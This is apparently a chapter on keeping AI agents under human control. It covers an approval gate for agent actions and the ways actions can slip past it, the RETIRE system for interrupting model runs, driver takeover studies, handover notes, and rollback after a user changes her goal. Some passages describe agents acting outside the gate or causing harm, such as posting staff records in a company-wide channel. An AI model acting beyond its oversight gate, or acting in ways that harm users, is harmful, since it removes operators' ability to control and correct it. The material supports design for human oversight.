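Even a program this small is easy to get wrong. An early version of the gate could release the same action twice, which Khan discovered by testing it with long random sequences of commands. A computer check of every possible order of events in a small model of the gate found another fault, which left an action marked as both released and rejected.

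The guarantee holds only for actions that pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, the gate doesn't restrict it. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with a visible error the first time somebody uses it. The file migration would need further restrictions, because an agent can delete a file on a shared disk without triggering the network block.

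The gate also can't stop an action once it has released it. If the traveller presses stop while an approved payment is waiting for the bank's reply, the payment may still go through. To keep the promise about cancellation, the software should report the task as cancelled only after confirming the outcome of any action already released.

Long waits are easier to handle. If the operator doesn't answer, Khan's gate keeps the action on hold, and a developer can add a timer that rejects it after a set period. In a test with a half-second limit, the action stayed rejected even when an approval arrived late. If the gate is out of service, the tools don't act. This makes the agent less reliable but suits actions that can't be reversed.

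### Replacing a run without losing its work

An operator who interrupts with a new instruction wants the agent to abandon part of its work and keep the rest. Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA designed a system called RETIRE to handle such interruptions. It works inside vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server.

In their example, a coding agent is changing an API, the interface through which other programs use a piece of code. While the model is still reading the project, the user tells the agent to leave the API alone and change only the code behind it. Any text the model has written for the old plan should not be used. But the new plan still depends on reading the same project, which takes time. As it reads, a model stores intermediate results for each *token* (a word or part of a word) in a cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. An ordinary abort may lose this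 cache.

RETIRE numbers each attempt at a task. When the user's new instruction replaces version 1 with version 2, the system goes through five stages:

1. *Revoke authority.* Version 2 becomes the current version. The server checks the version number of each piece of output, and checks it again at the moment of delivery in case the output was already waiting in a queue.
2. *Fence old work.* The server starts no more computation for version 1. Computation already running on the graphics processors continues to the next safe point, a place in the model's calculation where it can stop. Each processor then confirms that it will write nothing more to the cache.
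3. *Certify reusable state.* The server finds the longest opening stretch of text that both versions share. It keeps only the part that every processor has finished, and checks that the cached results belong to the right user and the right model settings. If a check fails, version 2 starts from nothing.
4. *Resume.* Version 2 takes over the certified part of the cache and reads only the text that is new.
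5. *Reclaim.* The server frees the rest of version 1's memory once nothing is using it. Version 2 doesn't wait for this.

The order matters because version 1 could corrupt version 2's memory if version 2 took over the cache before version 1 had stopped writing to it. Revoking authority comes first because it takes effect at once, while the old computation may need a little longer to stop.

The time saved has two parts. With an ordinary abort and a fresh start, the user waits for

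$$T_{\text{abort}} = T_{\text{tail}} + T_{\text{full}},$$

where $T_{\text{tail}}$ is the time until the server can drop the old work and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the time to read the whole text again. With RETIRE the wait is

$$T_{\text{versioned}} = T_{\text{safe}} + T_{\text{align}} + T_{\text{suffix}},$$

the time to reach a safe point, certify the cache and read only the changed ending. In a test with an 8,192-token text, 90% of it shared between the versions, the new version produced its first token 17.1% sooner than after an ordinary abort. Stopping the old work faster saved 5.6% on its own, and reusing the cache saved 10.3%.

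The gain is much larger when other users' work has pushed the shared text out of memory, and it disappears when the server's ordinary cache has kept all of that text. RETIRE also slows uninterrupted work by about 1%.

RETIRE's effect on leftover output matters more to the operator than speed. After 18 ordinary aborts, the receiving program got 170 tokens from the old runs, about nine per abort, whereas with RETIRE it got none. Those tokens are harmless if they are conversation, but they could also be the end of a command that the agent's software was waiting to carry out.

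Zhang and colleagues also replayed real interruptions from the busiest two minutes in a month of a coding agent's records, when users or the software replaced running work 24 times across three tasks. With ordinary aborts, old runs piled up until 22 were active at once. Only three of the nine final versions produced any output before the test ended, and those three took a median of 87 seconds to start. With RETIRE, all nine made progress, typically starting within half a second. The replay used the real timing of the interruptions but artificial text, with nothing for the versions to share, so the improvement came entirely from clearing away old work. The system's own designers ran the test, and most users interrupt less often.

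RETIRE controls the model's output and cache, and leaves outside actions to the agent's own software. Suppose the traveller changes her request from three hotel nights to four. RETIRE can keep an unfinished three-night order from leaving the server, but it can't stop one that has already reached the browser. A gate like Khan's could still hold that order if it needed approval, and would drop it if the agent's software cancelled the old run at the same moment. If the gate had already released the order, neither system would prevent a double booking, because the new order is for four nights and belongs to a new run, so the gate would treat it as a different action and let the agent pay again.

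## Giving the human time and information to take over

When an agent stops, the operator must take over a task she may only have been watching. She needs to work out what is happening before she can decide what to do, and she may also have to relearn how the task responds to her actions. The plant operators Bainbridge described gave themselves a quarter of an hour or more to do this. A driver whose automated car can't handle the road ahead may get a few seconds. Researchers have measured the problem most carefully in cars.

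In a typical experiment, a real or simulated car drives itself until it issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a symbol on the dashboard. The *time budget* is how long the driver then has before the car reaches something it can't handle, such as a blocked lane. The *takeover time* is how long she takes after the request to first brake, steer or press a button, so it doesn't measure how well she responds.

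### From the first touch to steady steering

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the variation in takeover times comes from urgency. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. A driver's fast reaction in an emergency is therefore weak evidence of how long she would take if nobody rushed her.

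Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while looking at something without holding it added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. In ordinary use, a driver may go weeks between takeovers, so the slower first attempts are probably a better guide to real takeover times.

These figures are averages. Martens and Zhang, two of the same researchers, point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer and that collisions come from these outliers.

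Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured unhurried takeovers. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in a simulator that prompted them every 30 to 45 seconds to take control or give it back. They were to do so only when they felt it was safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports a median takeover time of 4.57 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and 6.06 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest takeover took 25.75 seconds. These drivers were getting constant practice, so people who had been reading for an hour might well be slower.

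Touching the wheel is also only the start of taking over. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, recorded how 37 drivers steered during the first minute after a simulated car switched off its automation. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, and in another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

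For about ten seconds after the switch, drivers made few steering corrections and the car hardly drifted within its lane. This steadiness probably means that they had not really begun to steer, rather than that they were driving well. Between 10 and 15 seconds, the corrections and the drifting both increased sharply, then levelled off after 35 to 40 seconds. This handover transient lasted more than ten times as long as the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

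The two numbers come from different situations. Eriksson's thesis notes that Merat's drivers were not asked in advance to take over, which may explain their slow start. Merat's study also had no fully manual drive for comparison, so we know that steering had mostly stopped changing after 35 to 40 seconds, but not whether it was as good as usual by then.

Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers take over from an automated car better when they expect the switch. Drivers kept their eyes more steadily on the road after switches at fixed intervals, while their gaze was erratic for up to 40 seconds after unpredictable ones. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the car was programmed to make the unpredictable switches when the driver was looking elsewhere.

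At 110 km/h a car covers 92 metres in 3 seconds and 306 metres in 10 seconds. The measured times correspond to these distances:

| Time | Distance at 110 km/h | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 83 m | An average driver in the meta-analysis has touched the controls |
| 6.06 s | 185 m | Half of the unhurried readers have taken over |
| 10 s | 306 m | Merat's drivers are beginning to correct their steering |
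| 25.75 s | 787 m | The slowest unhurried driver has taken over |
| 40 s | 1,222 m | Merat's drivers are steering steadily |

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) calls the period after the driver first touches the controls *stabilization*. It cites an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision. A study that measured only takeover time would count them as having taken over.

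### Relearning the wheel

Suppose a driver turns on the automation in slow traffic and takes over again at motorway speed. The same turn of the wheel now moves the car sideways much faster than it did when she last steered. She may turn the wheel too far even if she knows this.

*Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016) tested handover in a real car on a track. Kubota (2016) describes the experiment for Stanford University. Twenty-two drivers spent 15 seconds steering along a straight and through a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. After four rounds, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that turning the steering wheel by 30 degrees turned the front wheels by 15 degrees instead of 2.

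The researchers told the drivers about the change and let them try the steering on the straight. Their steering through the lane change was still clearly different from before. After ten rounds, the researchers restored the original ratio, and the drivers then turned the wheel too little because they had adapted to the sensitive steering and had to adapt back.

A driver's motor memory therefore resembles the memory of an idle controller that nobody has updated. An explanation did not update it either, because this kind of learning needs practice. A car with adjustable steering could help by responding as it did when the driver last steered, at least until she has been steering again for a while.

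The change in the experiment was much larger than a change of speed normally produces, and no driver missed the turn. Russell and colleagues also found that drivers didn't need to relearn anything after a change in steering torque, which is how heavy the wheel feels. So designers can probably worry less about steering torque than about how far the car turns when the driver moves the wheel.

### How much warning to give

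Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. The time budgets that researchers recommended ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments had used 7 seconds, which several researchers have since found too short for a distracted driver. The review proposes setting the budget separately for each takeover:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}.$$

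The buffer is time for the driver to look around, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out after her first input. Subtracting the measured takeover times from the recommended budgets gave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives a total of 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 264 metres.

That total is an average over experiments with different drivers and different standards of success, so it isn't a safe minimum. With the same buffer, a driver who is reading and needs 6 seconds to take over would need a time budget of 12 seconds. Liang and colleagues expect that slower drivers generally need a longer buffer as well. A car would have to estimate both the takeover time and the buffer before it issues the request. According to the review, the most dependable clues are where the driver is looking and whether her hands and feet are ready.

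A request can come too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm if it arrives long before any visible problem. One study in the review found that 7 seconds of warning was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) explains why time budgets from emergency experiments are poorly suited to routine takeovers. Drivers with too little time may swerve or brake hard, which is acceptable when the alternative is a crash but endangers other people when the car is only approaching its exit. Eriksson's thesis adds that short warnings are often unnecessary, since a navigation system can identify exits and many roadworks well in advance. If a load has just fallen off a lorry, however, the range of the car's sensors limits how much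 warning the driver can get.

Some cars give almost no warning before the driver has to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports road tests of two cars that issued takeover requests about half a second before leaving their lane, which is some 15 metres at 110 km/h. A driver would already have to be watching the road to respond in time, so the request would add little.

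### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and take over the driving, mainly on motorways. It has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). A January 2023 amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

The regulation calls its takeover request a *transition demand*. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, slowing to a stop. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it can start immediately after a severe failure. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 110 km/h, it would travel 306 metres during the 10-second wait and another 117 metres while braking at that rate.

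The driver can override the system at any time. When the car issues the demand, it must also turn off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else, according to the copy of the rules on MarkLines, a car-industry information service. This doesn't help with a phone in her hand, the distraction that slowed drivers most in the meta-analysis.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take hold of the wheel. But the automation switches off when a driver takes control, so a driver who takes over after three seconds loses the remaining seven. She could meet every requirement and still steer badly for the next half minute.

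On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader rule, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers have to make a documented case that their system is safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a car without a driver, a safe stop can't depend on a takeover. Other cars may still rely on a "fallback user", a person who has to step in when the system issues a request. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, wants that person's role to be clear and the same in every set of rules (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

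### Fading out the automation

An automated car can also hand over gradually. The driver and the automation both apply *torque* (turning force) to the steering wheel, and the automation's share shrinks:

$$\tau(t) = \tau_{\text{driver}}(t) + \lambda(t)\,\tau_{\text{auto}}(t).$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the automation acts at full strength and 0 when it no longer contributes to control. An abrupt switch drops $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 instantly.

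Suppose the automation is holding the wheel in a bend with 3 newton-metres of torque. After an abrupt switch, the driver must supply all of it at once, and if her grip is loose, the wheel begins to straighten and the car drifts outwards. If $\lambda$ falls steadily over 5 seconds, she has to add only 0.6 newton-metres each second and can feel which way to turn the wheel. The car travels 153 metres in that time.

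In Merat's experiment, drivers steered very little for ten seconds after an abrupt switch, then made a burst of corrections. A fade could cover those ten seconds, but one with a fixed duration could end too soon. A 5-second fade, for example, would have ended before many of Merat's drivers began to correct their steering. It would be better to reduce $\lambda$ only as the driver's own torque replaces the automation's, and to start a minimal-risk manoeuvre if that never happens.

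During a fade, the wheel gets heavier for the driver as the automation's share of the steering falls. Russell's team found that drivers cope with changes in torque without relearning. But according to the same results, drivers also need to practise with the car's real response. While the automation is still correcting some of their mistakes, they are learning to steer a car that will respond differently once the automation has gone.

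Sharing the wheel also risks a struggle between the driver and the automation, like the one at Nagoya. A driver who swerves around a child needs full control immediately, so a firm turn of the wheel should end the fade. A fade can also become unstable partway through, as in Niemann, Stoustrup and Abrahamsen's example, and nobody can rule that out without an exact model of the driver, which doesn't exist.

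Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a particular fade helps. Harbott, one of Russell's co-authors, told Kubota that each handover method will need its own detailed research. A fair test would compare the fade with an abrupt switch for drivers who have been looking away. It would track their lane position for at least a minute, because a shorter test might end before they are steering on their own.

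### An agent that can wait

Most software agents don't have this problem, because they can pause their task. If the Lisbon traveller's agent stops at a safe point, it does nothing further on the task while she finds out what is going on. She can take 40 seconds or 40 minutes, and the agent doesn't need to predict which.

The human has a deadline again if something outside the agent has a time limit. Suppose an airline holds a seat for 20 minutes after the agent selects it. If the agent selects the seat before asking the traveller for her passport number, her time budget is 20 minutes, and she may be at lunch. The agent should ask before it selects the seat. If it can't, the request should state when the hold expires and what will happen if she doesn't answer. Letting the hold lapse is equivalent to a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and it's usually better than buying a ticket she might not want.

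Waiting also causes problems, because the longer the traveller is away, the less she remembers about the task. But an agent that stops too often saves her very little work, so it helps to know when people want to step in.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected 400 web tasks in a dataset called CowCorpus. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. They worked with a browser agent that they could pause or override at any step. On average, users performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own. (These averages imply about 500 human actions in all, although the paper also gives a total of 1,476.)

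Users stepped in when the agent had clicked the wrong thing, was repeating itself, or couldn't operate a complicated page. They also stepped in to prevent mistakes that would be hard to undo, and when the agent was heading for a result they didn't want, often because they hadn't mentioned a preference until they saw the agent go against it.

The researchers sorted the users into four styles, partly by each user's *handback rate*, the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action.

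| Style | How users stepped in | Handback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom and late, often to finish the task themselves | Low |
| Hands-on | Often, for many steps, and fairly late | Medium |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Too few interventions to compare |
| Collaborative | Earlier, selectively and briefly | High |

The researchers chose the number of styles, and 20 people are too few to show that everyone fits one of them. The differences still matter for design, because someone who usually finishes the job herself needs to know everything that remains, while someone who makes one correction and hands the task back mainly needs to find the mistake quickly.

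### Predicting when the user will step in

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. An agent could then ask for help when a model predicts an intervention and carry on otherwise. The best model was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps. But users had intervened at only 37 of those steps, so a program that never predicts an intervention gets the same score.

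The model's other scores, which give a better idea of its value, imply that it caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Asking at every step would have caught all 37, with 214 false alarms. About half of the model's requests would have been welcome, but it would have missed most of the moments when users wanted to step in, so users still need a way to interrupt at any time.

The paper reports that training increased the share of steps the models got right by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The untrained models were right on only 18% and 24% of the steps. The best trained model scored 0.303 on timing, compared with 0.293 for Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from 2025 that was not trained on these data.

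The researchers then built the predictor into a browser extension. Sixteen people used it and rated it on six questions, including whether it gave them a sense of control and whether the effort of stepping in was justified. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and the researchers did not assign versions at random. This suggests that people like an agent that asks less often, but a study of how well they complete their tasks would be stronger evidence that the predictor chooses the right moments.

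### What a handover note should contain

When the traveller takes over, the agent's transcript may run to hundreds of clicks and pages, so she needs a short note instead. Hospitals have the best evidence on how to write one, because doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a handover format called I-PASS with junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. The researchers compared error rates before and after the hospitals introduced the programme, over 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from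 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The trial had no randomly chosen control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. But harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. The programme also included training and observation of the doctors, so a printed form alone might achieve less.

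The format fits an agent's task quite well. Suppose the traveller takes over while the agent is paying for the hotel:

| I-PASS | In the agent's note |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | The hotel holds the room until 14:20, which is 12 minutes from now |
| Patient summary | The return flight is booked and paid for; the room is reserved for three nights |
| Action list | Settle the hotel payment, then book a restaurant |
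| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The first payment attempt had no reply, so check the bank before trying again; the plan assumes she leaves on Thursday |
| Synthesis by the receiver | She confirms or corrects the dates before the payment page accepts a new attempt |

The entry about the bank is the most important, because a list of finished and unfinished steps would have no place for a payment whose outcome is unknown. The assumption about Thursday matters almost as much, since many CowCorpus users noticed a missing preference only when they saw the agent ignore it. If the agent was stuck, the note should also list what it has already tried.

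The software should list the completed actions from its own records, with booking references and links for checking them. A language model can leave out or misstate an action when it summarises a long transcript. The model is better suited to explaining its plan and assumptions, which the records may not contain.

How much to write depends on how long the user has been away. In CowCorpus, people spent an average of 24 seconds acting in each assigned task, so a two-minute briefing would take longer than the intervention. A user who has been watching may need only one line about the action that was in progress. The traveller who closed her laptop at lunch needs the full note, with the 14:20 deadline first.

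## Deciding what to keep and what to undo when the goal changes

The traveller now knows what her agent has done, but her meeting will run until Friday, so she needs a later flight home and a fourth night in the hotel. The agent could start again from nothing, carry on and fit the new dates in where it can, or undo part of its work. The best choice depends largely on which of its actions it can take back. (If the outcome of a payment is still unknown, the agent has to find that out first.)

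### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world state:

| Class | Can the agent undo it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | There is nothing to undo | Searching for flights |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Creating a draft document |
| Compensable | Not exactly, but a further action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
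| Irreversible | No, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of a file |

They call the first class "idempotent", which is confusing because programmers normally use that word for actions that are safe to repeat. Setting a meeting's date to Friday is idempotent in the usual sense, even though it changes the calendar. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, has separate labels for tools that only read and tools that are safe to repeat.

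The idea of compensation comes from databases. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all, and a long one can hold up shorter ones that need the same data. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run between them. If the saga can't finish, the database runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the parts that have already taken effect.

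Compensating is different from restoring an old copy. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes others have made since. If a colleague has added comments to the traveller's itinerary, going back to yesterday's version would delete them.

How reversible an action is can also change over time. A hotel may allow free cancellation until 18:00 and charge for the whole stay after that. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for preventing risky tool use, scores reversibility by degree instead of treating it as yes-or-no.

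An action's class can depend on the instruction too. According to Zhai and colleagues, once an irreversible action conflicts with a new instruction, the agent can't satisfy that instruction in full. This follows from their definitions, but a traveller with a non-refundable Thursday ticket can still fly on Friday if she loses the fare and buys another ticket. Her request becomes impossible only if it set a budget she can no longer keep to.

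### The cost of rolling back

Suppose the agent has taken $n$ steps when the new instruction arrives. It keeps the first $k$ steps and undoes or discards the rest. Zhai and colleagues define the *adaptation cost* as

$$\text{AdaptCost}(k) = C_{\text{comp}}(k) + C_{\text{waste}}(k),$$

where $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of compensating for the discarded steps and $C_{\text{waste}}$ is the work that went into them.

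Their rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, and to roll back to just before it. If that action is step $i$, the agent keeps $k = i - 1$ steps. The proof that this is the cheapest rollback point needs three assumptions:

1. *Separability.* The first $k$ steps fit the new instruction if and only if every compensable or irreversible action among them does.
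2. Rolling back further never makes the compensation cheaper.
3. Rolling back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

By the first assumption, the agent can roll back to any point before step $i$, but a later point would leave the conflict in place. By the other two, going back further than necessary can't lower the cost, so $k = i - 1$ is the best choice. (Zhai and colleagues conclude that it is the only best choice, but their assumptions allow ties.)

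### Nine steps towards Lisbon

In this version of the trip, the agent buys the two flights separately and has taken nine steps before the traveller changes her dates:

| Step | Action | Class | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for flights | No effect | None |
| 2 | Search for hotels | No effect | None |
| 3 | Write an itinerary that ends on Thursday | Reversible | None |
| 4 | Buy Monday's flight out | Compensable | €60 |
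| 5 | Buy Thursday's flight home | Compensable | €50 |
| 6 | Reserve the hotel for three nights | Compensable | €20 |
| 7 | Put Thursday's flight in her calendar | Reversible | None |
| 8 | Reserve a restaurant table for Tuesday | Compensable | €10 |
| 9 | Email her dates to a colleague in Lisbon | Compensable | €5 |

The €5 is for the bother of sending a correction. If each discarded step also counts as €1 of work, the options compare as follows:

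| Response | Steps undone or discarded | Compensation | Discarded work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 1 to 9 | €145 | €9 | €154 |
| Follow the rule | 5 to 9 | €85 | €5 | €90 |
| Undo only what conflicts | 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 | €75 | €5 | €80 |

Ignoring the new date costs nothing by this measure, but the traveller flies home a day early. If the agent carries on with its plan and tries to add the new date, it may buy a Friday ticket without cancelling the Thursday one. If the Thursday ticket cost €180, she loses the full €180 instead of the €50 fee.

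The rule saves €64 compared with starting again, mainly because the agent keeps the flight out. But it isn't the cheapest option here. The agent cancels Tuesday's restaurant table only because it booked the table after the flight home. The proof compares different points to roll back to, and doesn't cover undoing some later steps while keeping others.

Changing a booking may be cheaper than cancelling it. If the hotel will add a fourth night to the reservation, the agent avoids the €20 fee and keeps step 6, so the total cost of undoing only what conflicts falls to €59.

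### Where the assumptions fail

Separability already fails at step 3. The itinerary has the wrong date, but the rule doesn't check it because the agent could undo it exactly. Zhai and colleagues argue that a language model can work out its conclusions again from the steps it keeps, and it may well notice a wrong date. A mistake is harder to spot once it has carried over into another step. Suppose the agent had used the itinerary to draft an expenses form before buying anything. The form would give only a total for meals, which would be a day short without any mention of Thursday.

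Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, proves that a fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement will sometimes keep a stale result or discard a good one. In one of his examples, an agent searches for hotels and filters them by location, then by rating. The user then says she would rather be near the airport. Her rating requirement hasn't changed, but the agent applied it to hotels in the wrong area, so the result is stale. In another task, the same requirement might belong to a step whose inputs are all still valid. The rule has to give the same answer in both cases, even though only the second result is worth keeping.

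One solution is to record which requirements and earlier results each step used. When the user changes her mind, a language model identifies only the kind of change, and an ordinary program then marks every step that depends on what changed. On a simulated travel-planning benchmark with 1,080 changes, this approach always produced a correct plan when given the correct kind of change, and it cost 43% less than starting again. When GPT-4o had to identify the kind of change from everyday wording, the approach achieved 90% of the possible savings. Judging each result separately achieved only 44%, on an easier version of the test.

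*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses similar tracing to repair the work of agents that relied on a wrong memory. It also keeps a later result if other trusted information supports it. Both methods can find the expenses form but can't get money back from an airline.

The second assumption fails when canceling several things together is cheaper. Suppose the airline cancels both flights for €40 in total, less than the €50 for the flight home alone. Rolling back to before step 4 then costs €81, while following the rule costs €90. Zhai and colleagues mention such discounts, but their simulated tools didn't offer any.

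The third assumption is safe as long as no discarded step has a negative cost. But the formula leaves out the work and expense still to come. An agent that cancels both flights has to buy Monday's again, perhaps at a higher fare, and the adaptation cost doesn't include that.

### What happened in StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three jobs with simulated tools: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each job had 12 to 15 steps. Just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, a message arrived that contradicted it. For example, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner.

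The main experiment had 1,008 runs, 144 for each of seven methods. The agent was DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, and a separate DeepSeek model scored each result from 1 to 5. These are the averages for five of the methods:

| Method | Quality | Wasted actions | Total steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77,100 |
| Restart completely | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
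| Follow the rollback rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Add the new instruction and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110,000 |

The rule did about as well as a restart (the difference of 0.10 could easily be chance) and wasted far fewer actions. However, the test almost guaranteed low waste, because the conflict was always with the action the agent had just taken, which left only about one action to discard. In further runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model, the goal changed after the agent had taken all the compensable and irreversible actions. The rule still wasted far fewer actions, 2.10 compared with 7.67 for a restart.

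The practical saving was smaller than these figures suggest. In the main experiment, restarting took only 2.6 more steps in total than following the rule, and it used fewer tokens. Keeping earlier work saved the agent some steps, but it used up most of that saving on the way to the new goal.

The rule scored higher than carrying on when the user tightened a requirement, for example by setting a budget limit (2.72 against 1.92), but the two scored about the same when the user only added something (3.60 against 3.63). With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from 2025, restarting scored highest at 2.48, compared with 2.07 for the rule and 2.08 for ignoring the change. A weaker agent may not plan well enough to benefit from a half-finished task.

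Tests on real websites give a stronger reason not to restart. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the user's requirements while agents were working in a browser. They compared several ways to continue with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model. Agents that carried on with the extra messages met 64.7% of the requirements on average. This rose to 71.8% when all the messages were rewritten as one up-to-date goal and the browser was left where it was. When the goal was rewritten but the browser was reset, it was only 52.5%, partly because agents used up their 100 steps repeating earlier work. The tasks involved finding things more than buying them, so the results provide little evidence about cancellation fees.

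Chowdhury found something similar in 120 test runs with GPT-5. Agents that kept the existing world state and their whole message history passed 11% of the time, no better than after a restart. When he replaced the history with a short statement of what was done and what remained, they passed 52% of the time. In *DynaRev*, though, deleting the history in addition to rewriting the goal lowered the score to 66.3%. It seems best to keep the world state and rewrite the goal, but it is less clear how much of the old transcript to keep.

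### When the agent has already caused harm

Sometimes the agent's work was wrong from the start, as when it posts staff records in a channel the whole company can read. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) call getting back to a safe state *harm recovery*. They assume somebody has already detected the harm and study how to choose between possible repairs.

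In one study, 20 people with programming skills compared repair plans and explained their choices. Their answers led to a list of eight qualities of a good plan, including speed, comprehensiveness, respect for the user's choices, and focus, which means fixing the main problem without unnecessary changes. Then 230 people rated pairs of plans on these qualities and chose between them, giving 1,130 judgments.

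People preferred fast, focused plans. With the other ratings equal, each extra point out of five for speed raised the odds of their choosing a plan by about 29%, while each extra point for comprehensiveness lowered those odds by about 27%. This seems to favour changing the traveller's flight home over rebuilding her whole trip, although none of these people were judging a change of goal.

People who judged the same pair of plans also disagreed a lot. Their agreement scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in what people value, but some of it could come from careless answers or from plans that were about equally good.

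To use these preferences, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten repair plans for each incident and trained a small model on the judgments to pick one. In a second version, GPT-4.1 picked the plan using the list of eight qualities. They tested both versions on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop, each with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. Thirty people watched pairs of videos of the attempts and chose the better attempt in each pair.

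On a chess-style rating scale, the trained picker scored 120 points higher than Claude without a chosen plan, which means people would prefer the picker about 67% of the time. The version with the list scored 75 points higher than the same baseline and would be preferred about 61% of the time. The gains were clearest with the 15-step limit, which left less room for a poor plan.

Even a better repair may be incomplete. In the staff records example, the agent deletes the message, checks who can open the file, posts it in the right channel and explains the mistake, but can't do anything about colleagues who have already read it.

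### Irreversible steps last, and an undo for every tool

A change of goal is easiest to handle when it conflicts only with steps the agent hasn't taken yet. For sagas, Microsoft advises putting the steps that have a compensation first. The *pivot*, or point of no return, comes next, followed only by steps that the software can safely retry until they succeed. In its guide to compensation, Microsoft also advises delaying irreversible steps until all the critical checks have succeeded.

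For the Lisbon trip, the agent could search, write the itinerary and place free holds on the seats and the room. It would then show the traveller the dates and the total price, and pay only after she agrees. If she changes the dates before then, the agent only has to repeat a few searches. The agent can't wait forever, because holds expire and fares rise, but even a few minutes give her a chance to notice a mistake.

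The agent should also leave the bookings that are most likely to change until last, because the rollback rule undoes everything after the first conflict. If the agent had reserved Tuesday's restaurant before buying the flight home, following the rule would have cost €79 instead of €90.

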